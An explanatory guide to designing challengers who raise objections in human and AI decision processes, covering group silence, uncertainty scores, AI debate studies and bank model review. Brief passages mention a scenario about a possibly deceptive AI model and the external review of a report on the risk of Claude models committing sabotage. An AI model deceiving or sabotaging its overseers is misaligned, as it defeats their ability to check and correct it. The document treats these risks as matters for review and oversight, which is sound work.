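# How to design a dedicated challenger for human and AI decision processes

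## Why objections go unspoken and what a challenger does

A challenger is a person, team or AI system assigned to raise objections to a proposed decision, with no power to make it. The best-known example is the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate", who argued against candidates for sainthood. Organisations appoint challengers because people who doubt a plan often say nothing, and the plan then goes ahead as if everyone agreed.

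Jerry Harvey, a management expert, published an example in 1974. A couple and the wife's parents are at home in Coleman, Texas, on a hot afternoon when her father suggests driving about 50 miles to Abilene for dinner. The wife says it sounds like a great idea. Her husband thinks the drive is too long and too hot, but he assumes he is the only one who objects, so he agrees as long as her mother wants to go. Her mother says that of course she does. The drive is dusty, the food is bad, and they get home four hours later. The mother then admits that she would rather have stayed. None of the four had wanted to go, including the father, who had suggested the trip because he thought the others might be bored.

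In that story the father-in-law is the proposer, meaning whoever puts forward an option. The family is the decider, meaning the person, group or AI system with authority to accept or reject the proposal. An objection is a stated reason why a proposal may be wrong, specific enough for someone to check or answer. "It is 50 miles each way in this heat" is an objection, but "I'm not sure about this" is too vague to be one. Nobody on the porch raised an objection, so there was only withheld dissent, which is disagreement that a group member keeps private.

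Some other roles are easy to confuse with the challenger's. A veto holder can stop a decision, whereas a challenger can only give the decider a reason against it, which the decider may answer and go ahead anyway. An auditor who reviews a decision afterwards knows how it turned out but is too late to change it. Whistleblowers usually act on their own initiative to expose wrongdoing, often outside normal channels and at personal risk. A challenger's job is to object within the normal process, mostly to proposals that are proper but may be mistaken.

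### Why people keep doubts to themselves

People stay silent in meetings for different reasons, which look much the same from the outside but need different remedies. The most obvious reason is fear of the consequences of speaking. Herbert Porter, an aide in Richard Nixon's 1972 re-election campaign, later attributed his silence over Watergate to the group pressure he expected and the fear of "not being a team player".

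Rank can have the same effect. In March 2005 Elaine Bromiley went into a British clinic for a routine sinus operation, and the doctors could not get a breathing tube into her windpipe. They kept trying instead of cutting a surgical airway, and she died that April. According to the review of her care, as quoted in RCEMLearning's *Elaine Bromiley Case*, the theatre staff "all seemed surprised" that nobody had made the cut. According to her husband's timeline, as summarised in Psych Safety's *Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley*, one nurse arranged an intensive care bed and then cancelled it after seeing the consultants' reaction. Another nurse announced that the tracheostomy set was available, and the consultants ignored her. Her announcement was closer to a hint than an objection, because it gave no reason why the present course was wrong.

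Assigning someone the role of challenger should reduce that person's fear of speaking up, because staying quiet would mean failing at the job. It does not directly help a nurse who lacks the role, and it does little for a challenger whose next promotion depends on the proposer. It also cannot by itself make a consultant listen.

The family in Coleman had nobody to fear, but each of them misread what the others wanted. Harvey called this the Abilene paradox, in which a group chooses something most of its members do not want because each believes the rest want it. In 2006, the academic staff of Makerere University Business School in Uganda voted to back a lawsuit against the Ministry of Education, with every member to contribute to the legal costs. Vincent Bagire later interviewed 68 employees, and most told him they had never thought the suit was a solution but had believed their colleagues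 strongly supported it. This fits the pattern Harvey described, although interviews after the event are weak evidence because people have reason to disown a decision they have come to regret.

A challenger gives such a group an opening, because once somebody has said that the drive is long, it is easy for others to agree. But everyone knows that objecting is the challenger's job, so the objection doesn't show how many people in the room privately share it. A secret vote before the discussion would show this, and with less effort.

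Deference to earlier speakers can silence people even when they aren't afraid and haven't misread what the others want. Suppose each member of a committee has a private hint about whether a plan will work, each hint is right two times in three, and the members speak in turn. The first two favour the plan. The third member's hint points the other way, but two hints outweigh one, so the third also favours the plan, and everyone after that reasons the same way. Economists call this an information cascade. When the plan is bad, the first two hints are both wrong one time in nine, and the committee then approves it no matter how many later members have hints against it.

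Concern for others may make the problem worse. In an online experiment with more than 600 participants, Lia Flores, Rachel Mannahan and Jinyeong Sohn found that people who cared more about how their actions affected others were more likely to end up in an Abilene paradox, especially when they were not the first to speak. Collecting written judgments before anyone talks addresses this cause directly. A challenger can interrupt a cascade only by giving a reason the others can check, because "I disagree" alone, from someone whose job is to disagree, gives them no information about the plan.

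Groupthink differs from all of these in that members may have no private doubts left to voice. Irving Janis, the psychologist who made the term famous in the 1970s, used it for close-knit groups whose wish for agreement overrides their judgment. Members come to believe that the group cannot fail. They explain away warnings and pressure anyone who wavers, and some decide on their own to keep unwelcome news from the leader. The family came home from Abilene annoyed, but a group affected by groupthink tends to feel good about its decision, because its members have talked themselves into it.

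Someone therefore has to produce the objections from scratch, and Janis recommended assigning a member to play devil's advocate. The evidence for groupthink is weaker than its fame suggests. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) points out that most research on it relies on ratings made after the event, which people's own theories about good teamwork can bias. A group this sure of itself also may not take an appointed critic seriously; "Choosing who should object" compares assigned critics with people who believe their objections. AI agents working as a team can withhold dissent too, as discussed in "Building a challenger into a team of AI agents".

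### Facts that nobody pools

A group can also go wrong when every member says honestly what they think. This happens when the facts behind an objection are spread across the group and nobody has enough of them to feel any doubt. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling facts that individual members hold.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, set out a small version. Three people must choose between options A and B. There are seven facts in favour of A and four in favour of B, all equally convincing, so anyone who saw all eleven would choose A. The facts reach the members like this:

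| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1 to b4 | A |

Each member knows three facts for A and four for B, so each initially prefers B. In a quick vote, they would all choose B, which is the wrong option. Discussion could correct this, because each member knows two facts for A that the others don't, and they all know the same four facts for B.

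Discussion favours B because facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one person knows then has a 30% chance of coming up, while one that all three know comes up unless all three leave it out, a probability of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. On average the group will hear 2.6 of the four facts for B and 2.5 of the seven for A, so B looks slightly stronger even though the full set of facts favours A. This assumes that people's preferences don't affect what they mention. Stasser and Titus expected people to mention facts that supported their existing choice more often, which would tilt the discussion further towards B.

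Their experiment used groups of four students at Miami University, who had to pick the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each, while each of the three had four bad points. In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member read only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones, although the four members together had all the information. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that other members might have different information.

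Of the 18 groups whose members had all the facts, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups whose facts were split among members. Discussion did not make up for the split. Where it steered everyone towards candidate B, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after it. All seven split groups that chose A had, by chance, started with at least two members who already preferred A. A was the "right" choice only in the sense that the combined file favoured A, so the experiment measures how well groups pool what they know. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues list several later studies that reproduced the result. Another obstacle they describe is that groups often start bargaining over their first preferences before they have gone through the facts.

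This is the hardest case for a challenger. A challenger who has read the same papers as everyone else can attack b1 to b4 skillfully and still never mention a5, because only Y knows it. The role could help if the challenger sees each member's material or is assigned to ask each member what they know that the others may not. Neither method would uncover a fact that no member knows, so the challenger would have to look for it outside the group.

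### The promoter of the faith

The Catholic Church built a challenger into its formal procedure for declaring saints. The official title was promoter of the faith, and "devil's advocate" was a nickname. The canon lawyer Gray (2015), in *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification*, traces the idea to medieval courts, where two parties argued opposite sides before an impartial judge. By the 13th century candidates for sainthood regularly had a postulator to argue for them, but nobody was specifically assigned to argue against them. Pope Leo X mentioned a promoter of the faith in a letter of 1519. Urban VIII appointed the first permanent one, Antonio Cerri, in January 1631, a year after a decree required the promoter to put his objections to each case in writing.

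Many accounts instead credit Sixtus V with creating the office, since he set up the Vatican department for these cases in 1588, but Gray finds no mention of the promoter in the department's founding document. Fanning (1911), in the *Catholic Encyclopedia* entry *Promotor Fidei*, dates the office as late as 1708.

Cerri's letter of appointment allowed him to see the whole file, draft the questions for witnesses, and speak at any meeting on a case, including one before the pope. By Fanning's time, the promoter's work included suggesting natural explanations for supposed miracles and selfish motives for apparently heroic deeds. He had no veto, because other people judged the answers to his doubts, but the case could not move forward until the postulator's side had answered them satisfactorily.

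How far he had to go in finding fault is less clear. Burtsell's *Advocatus Diaboli* (1907) describes a duty to write down every possible argument against the candidate, "even at times seemingly slight". Gray holds that the official who argued against candidates before Cerri's time never had to invent objections, and notes that in 1610 this official declared he had nothing to say against Charles Borromeo.

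The office changed in 1983. In *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, John Paul II (1983) wrote that bishops had often asked for a simpler process, and he gave the preparation of each case to new officials called relators. The promoter now chairs the meeting of theologians and votes in it, whereas under the older law, Gray observes, he could never vote for a candidate or even praise one. He still sends the theologians a list of questions to discuss, but nobody at their meeting, or at the later meeting of cardinals and bishops, has the specific duty to argue against the candidate. Alberto Royo Mejía, who held the post in 2024, saw more continuity. He told Catholic News Agency (2024) that the nickname had gone but "the idea is the same".

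Far more saints followed. John Paul II canonised 482 people, by the Pew Research Center's count, against about 300 in the previous 600 years. This increase alone does not show that the Church approved more people because it had stopped objecting. *Saints Marching In, 1590-2009* (Barro and McCleary, 2011) counts beatifications, the step before sainthood, and leaves out martyrs, whom popes often approve in large groups. It lists 285 beatifications from 1590 to 1982 and 345 from 1983 to 2009.

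But the 1983 reform changed several things at once. It cut the number of miracles a candidate needed at each step from at least two to one. The relators also cleared a bottleneck. The promoter had previously had to study every case alone, which Royo compared to "a very tight funnel". Barro and McCleary also see a response to competition from Protestant churches, and they find that John Paul II and his successor Benedict XVI named people at a much higher rate than earlier popes.

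The timing also fits the simple story badly, because beatifications had risen before the rules changed in 1983. John Paul II and Benedict XVI together beatified 371 non-martyrs by the end of 2009, and John Paul II beatified 26 of them before 1983. He had been pope for little more than four years by then, so he was already beatifying about six a year, while no earlier pope since 1590 had averaged more than two. The pace roughly doubled after 1983. The loss of a dedicated opponent may have contributed, but these figures don't separate its effect from those of the other changes. A higher count also wouldn't show that the decisions had become worse, since nobody has an independent test of who deserved to be a saint.

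## Deciding whether an uncertainty score is enough

A challenger takes time, as the Catholic Church found when one promoter of the faith had to study every case alone. By contrast, most AI systems can attach a probability to an answer with almost no extra computation, and a project manager can write "80% likely to work" on a proposal in a few seconds. If decision-makers could rely on a low probability as a sign to stop and think, many organisations could do without a challenger.

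### What the number means

An uncertainty score is a number, such as a probability or confidence level, that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. Checking a score of 80% takes many cases, because a single project will either succeed or fail. A person or AI system is calibrated if about 80% of the cases they put at 80% turn out as predicted, and the same holds for every other figure they use. If only 60% of the cases they put at 80% turn out as predicted, the person or system is overconfident.

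Calibration alone is not very useful. Suppose 80% of a company's projects succeed. An analyst who writes 80% on every proposal is perfectly calibrated, but the scores don't help anyone decide which proposals to examine. Another analyst writes 100% on half the proposals and 60% on the rest, and both figures prove accurate. This analyst is equally well calibrated, and the company also learns that all the failures will be among the proposals rated 60%. The second analyst gets a better Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and the scores are 0.16 for the first analyst and 0.12 for the second. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls the same ability to separate likely successes from likely failures "metacognitive sensitivity" in an AI system, meaning that the system tends to give its right answers higher confidence than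 its wrong ones.

Even the second analyst's 60% doesn't show why the analyst is unsure. A 40% chance of failure could come from one cracked part or from dozens of small, unrelated risks. Without knowing the source of the risk, nobody can tell which test would settle the question. The score also covers only the possibilities that the analyst or model considered, so a diagnostic system that divides 100% of the probability among three diseases assigns none to a fourth.

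### A worked example

Suppose a company gains 50 units if a project succeeds and loses 100 if it fails. A perfectly calibrated score gives the project an 80% chance of success. Going ahead is worth 0.80 × 50 − 0.20 × 100 = 20 units on average, and cancelling is worth 0, so the company should go ahead.

A challenger then points out a possible defect that accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points of failure risk. A test that costs 2 would show for certain whether the defect exists, and the company can cancel if it does.

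| The project | Chance | Go ahead now | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will succeed | 80% | +50 | +48 |
| Has the defect and would fail | 15% | −100 | −2 |
| Will fail for some other reason | 5% | −100 | −102 |
| Average value | | 20 | 33 |

Testing first is worth 0.80 × 50 − 0.05 × 100 − 2 = 33, which is 13 more than going ahead at once. The original score was correct, but it didn't show that the test was worth running. If the 20 points of risk had come from 20 unrelated causes of one point each, the score would still have been 80%. But a test for any one of those causes would cost 2 and save only 1, so the company would do better to go ahead without it.

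A more detailed score could in principle help by splitting the 20% into its causes. But somebody would first have to list specific ways the project could fail, which means raising objections, and then give each one a probability.

The challenger's estimate matters too, since the test is worth buying only if the defect explains more than two points of risk. But the estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. If the challenger had guessed 5 points instead of 15, the company would still have bought the test.

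A description of an unfamiliar failure can help even when the probability attached to it is unreliable, because the decider can ignore the number and investigate the failure. An adviser who calls a failure 5% likely when it is 95% likely has still helped a decider who had never thought of it. An adviser who overstates the risk wastes some of the decider's time. This argument is weaker when deciders are too busy to investigate, because they must rely on the stated number, and a consistently wrong number will mislead them. Wasted time also adds up, and "Testing whether the challenger finds real faults" includes a calculation of the time lost to false alarms.

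### Scores based on agreement

A common way to get an uncertainty score from an AI system is to ask it the same question many times and count how often the answers match. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict as the score. Others put the question to several AI agents and treat a unanimous answer as safe.

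The trouble is that the agents may all be repeating one rationale. If five agents read the same flawed report, they can agree completely and still have only one piece of evidence among them, much like the committee members in an information cascade. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ECMR*, call this "semantic false consensus" and estimate the risk of it with a formula:

r = g × (1 − H) × (1 − I)

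Here g is the share of support held by the leading answer, H measures how evenly that support is spread over different lines of reasoning, and I measures how much the pieces of evidence differ. All three run from 0 to 1. Suppose g is 0.95. If the agents rely on one shared rationale, H and I might both be 0.1, and r is about 0.77. If they reached the answer by different routes, H might be 0.8 and I 0.7, and r is about 0.06. A score based only on agreement would be 0.95 in both cases. A high r is a reason to check the answer, but the answer may still be right, since five agents can all repeat the same correct proof.

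Adding agents doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues also give a standard formula, in which N agents with an average correlation of ρ count as N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent pieces of evidence. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents count as about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred count as just under two.

Their system uses a calibrated version of r to stop a group of agents from finishing too early. When the risk is high, the system must take another step first, such as challenging or verifying the leading answer. On 9,000 medical, legal and financial questions, it answered 84.9% correctly, compared with 62.1% for a single direct answer from the same model. The rate of confident answers that were wrong or poorly supported fell from 40.7% to 17.0%.

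Most of that gain came from the extra steps themselves. The same agents following a fixed schedule averaged about 80%, so choosing the steps case by case added less than five points. The system also ran a verification step on at least 96% of questions at every level of difficulty. The experiment is therefore better evidence for checking answers than for using a score to decide which ones to check.

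Liu and colleagues' condition for when a check is worthwhile has the same form as the worked example. The loss from a confident error, times the probability of that error, times the share of that risk the check removes, must exceed the cost of the check. For the project above, this product is 100 × 0.20 × 0.75 = 15, which exceeds the check's cost of 2.

### How people use confidence displays

People can learn to read a skewed score if they see enough outcomes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people play 50 rounds of a game in which an AI named the most common colour in a cloud of moving dots and gave its confidence. Players guessed whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours were actually equally common, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. With an overconfident AI, players' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the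 last ten, about the same as with an AI with unskewed scores. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant a likely error, 44% of players failed to adapt.

Few boards get feedback like that. A company that makes four acquisitions a year and waits three years to judge each one would need about 15 years to see 50 results.

People who get no such feedback may follow the uncertainty score anyway. In an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw verdicts from an AI fact-checker and chose whether to use each one or do more research. The researchers picked the claims so that high certainty did not indicate whether a verdict was correct. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

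One group saw only the certainty figure, another also read the reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third read an explanation of its verdict. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they relied on the AI. This counts against the idea that just adding reasons for doubt helps people use a score better. However, everyone could also open the two documents behind each verdict, and most people did. Participants reported using those documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, so the written reasons may have added little new information.

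Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared probabilities with explanations directly. In both of their comparisons the AI was right on six questions out of ten, and each version of the display had 20 participants. On visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, and people who read its written explanations corrected 16.2%, but differences this large could have arisen by chance. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, the results went the other way:

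| What people saw with the AI's answer | Correct answers | AI errors they corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| An explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| An explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 47.5% |

The AI's explanations defended its answer rather than raising objections to it. But a reader can check a logical argument step by step and may notice where it fails, which isn't possible with a probability alone. Even so, people who read the explanations missed more than half of the AI's errors.

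Jain and colleagues found a display that avoided much of this trouble. They varied what human raters saw when checking the 280 sentences on which their fact-checking model was least confident. Raters who saw the model's verdict and confidence did worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. Raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations did better than unaided raters when the model was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong. In a later round with more practised raters, the quotations had no benefit, and the full display with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

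A display that describes the AI accurately may also do little to improve people's own calibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate and then worked without it. Only those who had seen an underconfident version of its scores became better calibrated. A well-calibrated version made no difference, probably because its scores were mostly close to 0% or 100% and gave people no example of caution.

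### How people use counterarguments

In most experiments on counterarguments, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers call this "debate" and often compare it with "consultancy", where one AI argues for a single answer that may be right or wrong. An ordinary meeting is closer to consultancy because only the proposer makes a case, and adding a challenger makes it more like debate.

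Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total, using questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but did not change significantly after consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

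A lone advocate can also leave people more sure of their mistakes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges' Brier scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy, where they heard only one advocate. A fluent objection could have the same effect if nobody answers it, so the decider also needs to hear the proposer's reply.

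Other results are less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that an AI was usually but not always right, and let them question it. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. Those arguments didn't improve accuracy overall, though they did on questions where the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues found that a pair of opposing AI write-ups neither helped nor hurt their raters, who may have ignored them.

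AI deciders also differ in how much debate helps them. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. An organisation that wants an AI system to weigh objections should test that system first.

Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, argue that systems should present competing hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation. Their position paper includes no experiment, but Jain and colleagues' success with quotations alone gives the idea some support.

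### What AI advisers leave out

A decider could also ask a general-purpose AI for advice and hope that it raises objections unprompted. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory research note, compares answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the advice its author wanted them to give. In one scenario, the chief executive of an AI company asks whether to pause development because the safety team cannot rule out that the company's latest model is deceptive. The AIs mostly analysed the company's strategic position in detail. They rarely questioned how the chief executive was making the decision or mentioned biases such as the comfortable belief that one's own company is more careful than its rivals.

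In another scenario, a legislative aide asks which of a dozen health bills a senator should prioritise. The senator wants bills that can pass and will be popular in her state. A couple of the AIs mentioned the large potential benefit of a pandemic preparedness bill, but only briefly. A score for each bill's chance of passing would not have drawn attention to that benefit either, because it doesn't measure how much good a bill would do.

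Forethought proposes instructions to correct this. The AI should look for options beyond the two the user named, and ask whether the decision process suits the stakes. It should raise important considerations openly, even ones the user did not ask about, and say directly when it disagrees. It should do more of this when the stakes are high, hold back when the user would find it preachy, and leave the decision to the user.

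The note describes only four scenarios, is based on a couple of days' work, and presents its conclusions as very tentative. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, the note suggests that an organisation should explicitly ask an AI for objections rather than wait for it to offer them. "Building an AI challenger for a human group" covers how to do that.

### When to use a score, a challenger or both

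Uncertainty scores are most useful for choosing which decisions to challenge. Jain and colleagues accepted their model's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and sent the rest to people. This left people only 280 of 1,918 sentences to check. On those sentences, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote 71.3%. Using the people's votes for those sentences raised accuracy over the whole set from 87.7% for the model alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people also saw the model's quotations.

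The method fails when a system is confident and wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it on a harder mixture of questions and gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, too little to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence did not identify those items. On deception-detection tasks, a right answer from the AI was no more likely than a wrong one to have the higher confidence score. The people were not experts, and specialists might have corrected more errors.

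Scores and objections also work well together. Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026), an opinion piece by two staff members of a US Army college, proposes an AI "Chief Skeptic" that would raise competing explanations and ask for numerical probabilities. Before the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, it would have asked for the probability of disaster given the data on temperature and the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Somebody had to suspect the seals before anyone could calculate that probability, so the question already includes an objection.

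An uncertainty score alone is enough when decisions are frequent and similar, mistakes do little harm, and results come back soon enough to check the score's calibration. For a rare or unfamiliar decision, where nobody has the track record to make a number very meaningful, an organisation should use a challenger and treat any probability as a rough guess. An organisation that makes many decisions, some of which would do serious harm if wrong, should use both. It should send the challenger every low-confidence decision, every decision whose failure would do severe harm, and a random sample of the rest to catch confident mistakes. With each objection, the challenger should name a test that would settle it, the test's cost, and roughly how much of the risk the objection explains. The decider should pay for the test when the expected loss it would prevent is greater than its cost.

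## Separating the challenger from those who propose and decide

To name a useful test, a challenger must first look hard for faults and report them honestly. Someone whose bonus depends on the project going ahead has a reason to avoid both. Making the challenger independent removes that reason, but it can also cut the challenger off from the people who know most about the project.

### Why one investigator may search only one side

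Economists have asked whether a decider should have one person investigate both sides of a question or give each side to a different person. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues for using two people. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends its model.

Suppose a city council can raise its bus budget, cut it or leave it alone. There may be a good reason to raise it and a good reason to cut it. Searching for either reason takes effort K and turns up evidence with probability x. The council changes the budget if it gets evidence for only one side. It leaves the budget alone if it gets no evidence, or if it gets evidence for both sides, because the two findings cancel out. The council can't see how hard anyone searched or write a contract based on the quality of the evidence, so it ties the searchers' pay to its decision.

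Let x be 0.3 and K be 1, and suppose one investigator gets a reward whenever the budget changes. Searching one side changes the budget 30% of the time. Searching both sides changes it when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. The second search adds only 12 percentage points to the chance of a reward, so the investigator will do it only if the reward is at least 1 ÷ 0.12, or 8.33. In general, the reward must be at least K/(x(1 − 2x)).

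With two advocates, one gets a reward only if the council raises the budget, and the other only if the council cuts it. An advocate who doesn't search gets nothing. An advocate who searches gets the reward when their search succeeds and the other advocate's fails, which happens 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the time. To make searching worthwhile, the reward must be K/(x(1 − x)), which is 4.76 when K = 1 and x = 0.3.

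| | One investigator | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward when the budget changes | 8.33 | 4.76, to the winning side |
| Chance that the council pays it | 42% | 42% |
| Expected total pay | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Total cost of both searches | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The council pays the advocates 2K in total, exactly what their effort is worth. It must pay the investigator 75% more, and the gap widens as evidence becomes easier to find. When x reaches 0.5, searching both sides changes the budget no more often than searching one, so no reward of this kind will motivate the investigator to do the second search. An investigator who can see the result of the first search before starting the second is even harder to motivate, because after finding a reason to raise the budget, they can only lose by looking for a reason to cut it.

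This result depends on tying pay to the decision. If the council could pay K/x for each piece of evidence, one investigator would search both sides for the same expected 2K. The model also assumes that people care only about expected money, that the council cannot fine them, and that the two searches succeed or fail independently. The abstract of *Partisan Advocates* reports that hiring people who already favour a side costs less than hiring impartial ones, even when contracts can reward information directly.

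Beniers and colleagues show that the order of the searches matters too. If both advocates search over the same two periods and one finds evidence early, the other can no longer win a change in their own direction. The decider then has to pay that second advocate for preserving the status quo, even though they sometimes did nothing. Letting one advocate finish before the other starts avoids this, because the decider can set the second reward after seeing what the first search found. But it means a slower decision or less searching. Many European governments prepare budgets in this order, with spending ministries making their case before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

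This order works well when the decider can only accept or reject a proposal. If the proposer finds no good reason for a change, nobody needs to look for reasons against it. With the numbers above, the challenger would search only 30% of the time, and the expected cost of searching would fall from 2 to 1.3.

### When evidence can be hidden or forged

In the model, nobody can conceal or forge evidence. If the single investigator could conceal it, a reward of 4.76 would be enough to make them search both sides, because they could hide a second finding that would otherwise cancel the first. But in the 9% of cases where both searches succeed, the investigator would mislead the council by reporting only one finding.

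Two opposing advocates have no wish to hide evidence for their own side, but they may hide evidence for the other side that they find by accident. The model rules out such accidental finds. An engineer looking for a cracked part may find a test result that clears it, and may not report that result if they earn a bonus for stopping the project. An opponent who can find the same result offers some protection. Beniers and colleagues cite a 1986 finding by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts that advisers with conflicting interests make it more likely that a naive decider hears the relevant facts. There is no such protection if only the challenger has access to the test records.

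Forgery does more damage because, if advocates can freely invent evidence, both will always have some, the council will always see two opposed cases, and neither advocate will bother to search for real evidence. The decider therefore needs objections that someone else can check.

Dewatripont and Tirole also assume that the decider can commit to payment by result. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) drops this assumption and studies experts who can hide what they find, which is closer to how most committees take advice.

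For an organisation, the useful part of the model is the division of labour. Copying its contract literally, by paying a challenger for every proposal they defeat, would reward exaggeration and false alarms. A safer bonus would depend on whether the objections were specific and fairly argued, even if they turned out to have good answers.

### Dissent among the people who carry out a plan

People who must carry out a decision can also restrain the person who makes it. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a manager who chooses between two projects and a subordinate who carries out the chosen one. Each may personally favour one of the projects. The manager has private information about which project is better, but success also depends on the subordinate's effort.

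Suppose the manager's information is right 70% of the time, and the manager would enjoy project 1's success twice as much as project 2's. Subordinates who trust the order work hard 80% of the time on a project they like and 40% on one they dislike. The information now points to project 2.

If the subordinate is sure to prefer project 1, ordering project 2 is worth 0.7 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.28 to the manager, and ordering project 1 is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.48, so the manager ignores the information and orders project 1. If the subordinate is equally likely to prefer either project, the chance of hard work is 60% whichever one the manager orders. Project 2 is then worth 0.42 and project 1 is worth 0.36, so the manager follows the information.

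Disagreement reduces effort here, because a like-minded subordinate would work hard 80% of the time on project 1 and a mixed one only 60%. But people have more reason to trust an order when they know that their manager can't simply choose a favourite. Landier and colleagues find that dissent is most likely to be worthwhile when information is useful and uncertainty is high. In Landier, Sraer and Thesmar's 2005 working paper of the same title, a firm that is almost sure the status quo is right does best with a manager and a subordinate who both favour it.

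The working paper also mentions a companion study, which found that companies performed better when most of their senior executives had been appointed before the chief executive. Those executives were therefore less likely to owe their jobs to the person they worked for. The economists warn that other explanations are possible, such as these executives being more willing to report misconduct to the board.

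In this model, people dissent by being reluctant to work, and a challenger who doesn't carry out the plan has no effort to withhold. A separate challenger may therefore reduce the loss of motivation, but the decider has less reason to listen. The challenger needs some other source of influence, such as a rule that the decider must answer objections before going ahead.

### Effective challenge in American banks

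American bank supervisors have applied similar ideas to the statistical models banks use to decide who gets a loan or how much capital to hold. The people who build a model are poorly placed to judge it, so in 2011 guidance the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve wrote that this depends on "incentives, competence, and influence".

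The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), the deposit insurer's version of the same text, recommends that reviewers generally have no responsibility for building or using the model and no stake in its approval. Their pay should depend on the quality of their reviews. They need technical skill, a good knowledge of the business that uses the model, and explicit authority to challenge the model's developers and take problems higher. Their own boss needs enough standing to get those problems fixed.

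The FDIC version also explains why a bank can't rely on complaints from the model's users. Users tend to examine the parts that affect their own results and are less likely to question an error in their favour. A trader whose bonus rises when a model understates risk will probably not report the error.

In April 2026 the supervisors replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps effective challenge and asks for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. Its definition doesn't mention pay. The supervisors now write that the quality of a review depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure", although they still warn about conflicts of interest between reporting lines. The 2011 guidance had already treated separation as a means and judged independence by "actions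 and outcomes". A bank could, for example, point to cases in which a review had changed a model or how staff used it.

Supervisors will not criticize banks for departing from the new guidance, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of both. A bank that wants a challenger for an AI agent can use the three conditions, but it can't cite the guidance as a rule requiring one.

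### Reviewers inside and outside Anthropic

AI companies have to judge whether their own products are safe, often using evidence that outsiders can't see. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an internal Alignment Stress-Testing team that looks for weaknesses in its safety methods and arguments. In 2025 this team reviewed a company report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published an external review of the same report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Both reviewers accepted the main conclusion but criticised parts of the argument. The internal team works for the company whose report it reviewed, and this case doesn't show how the team would fare if it rejected a commercially important conclusion.

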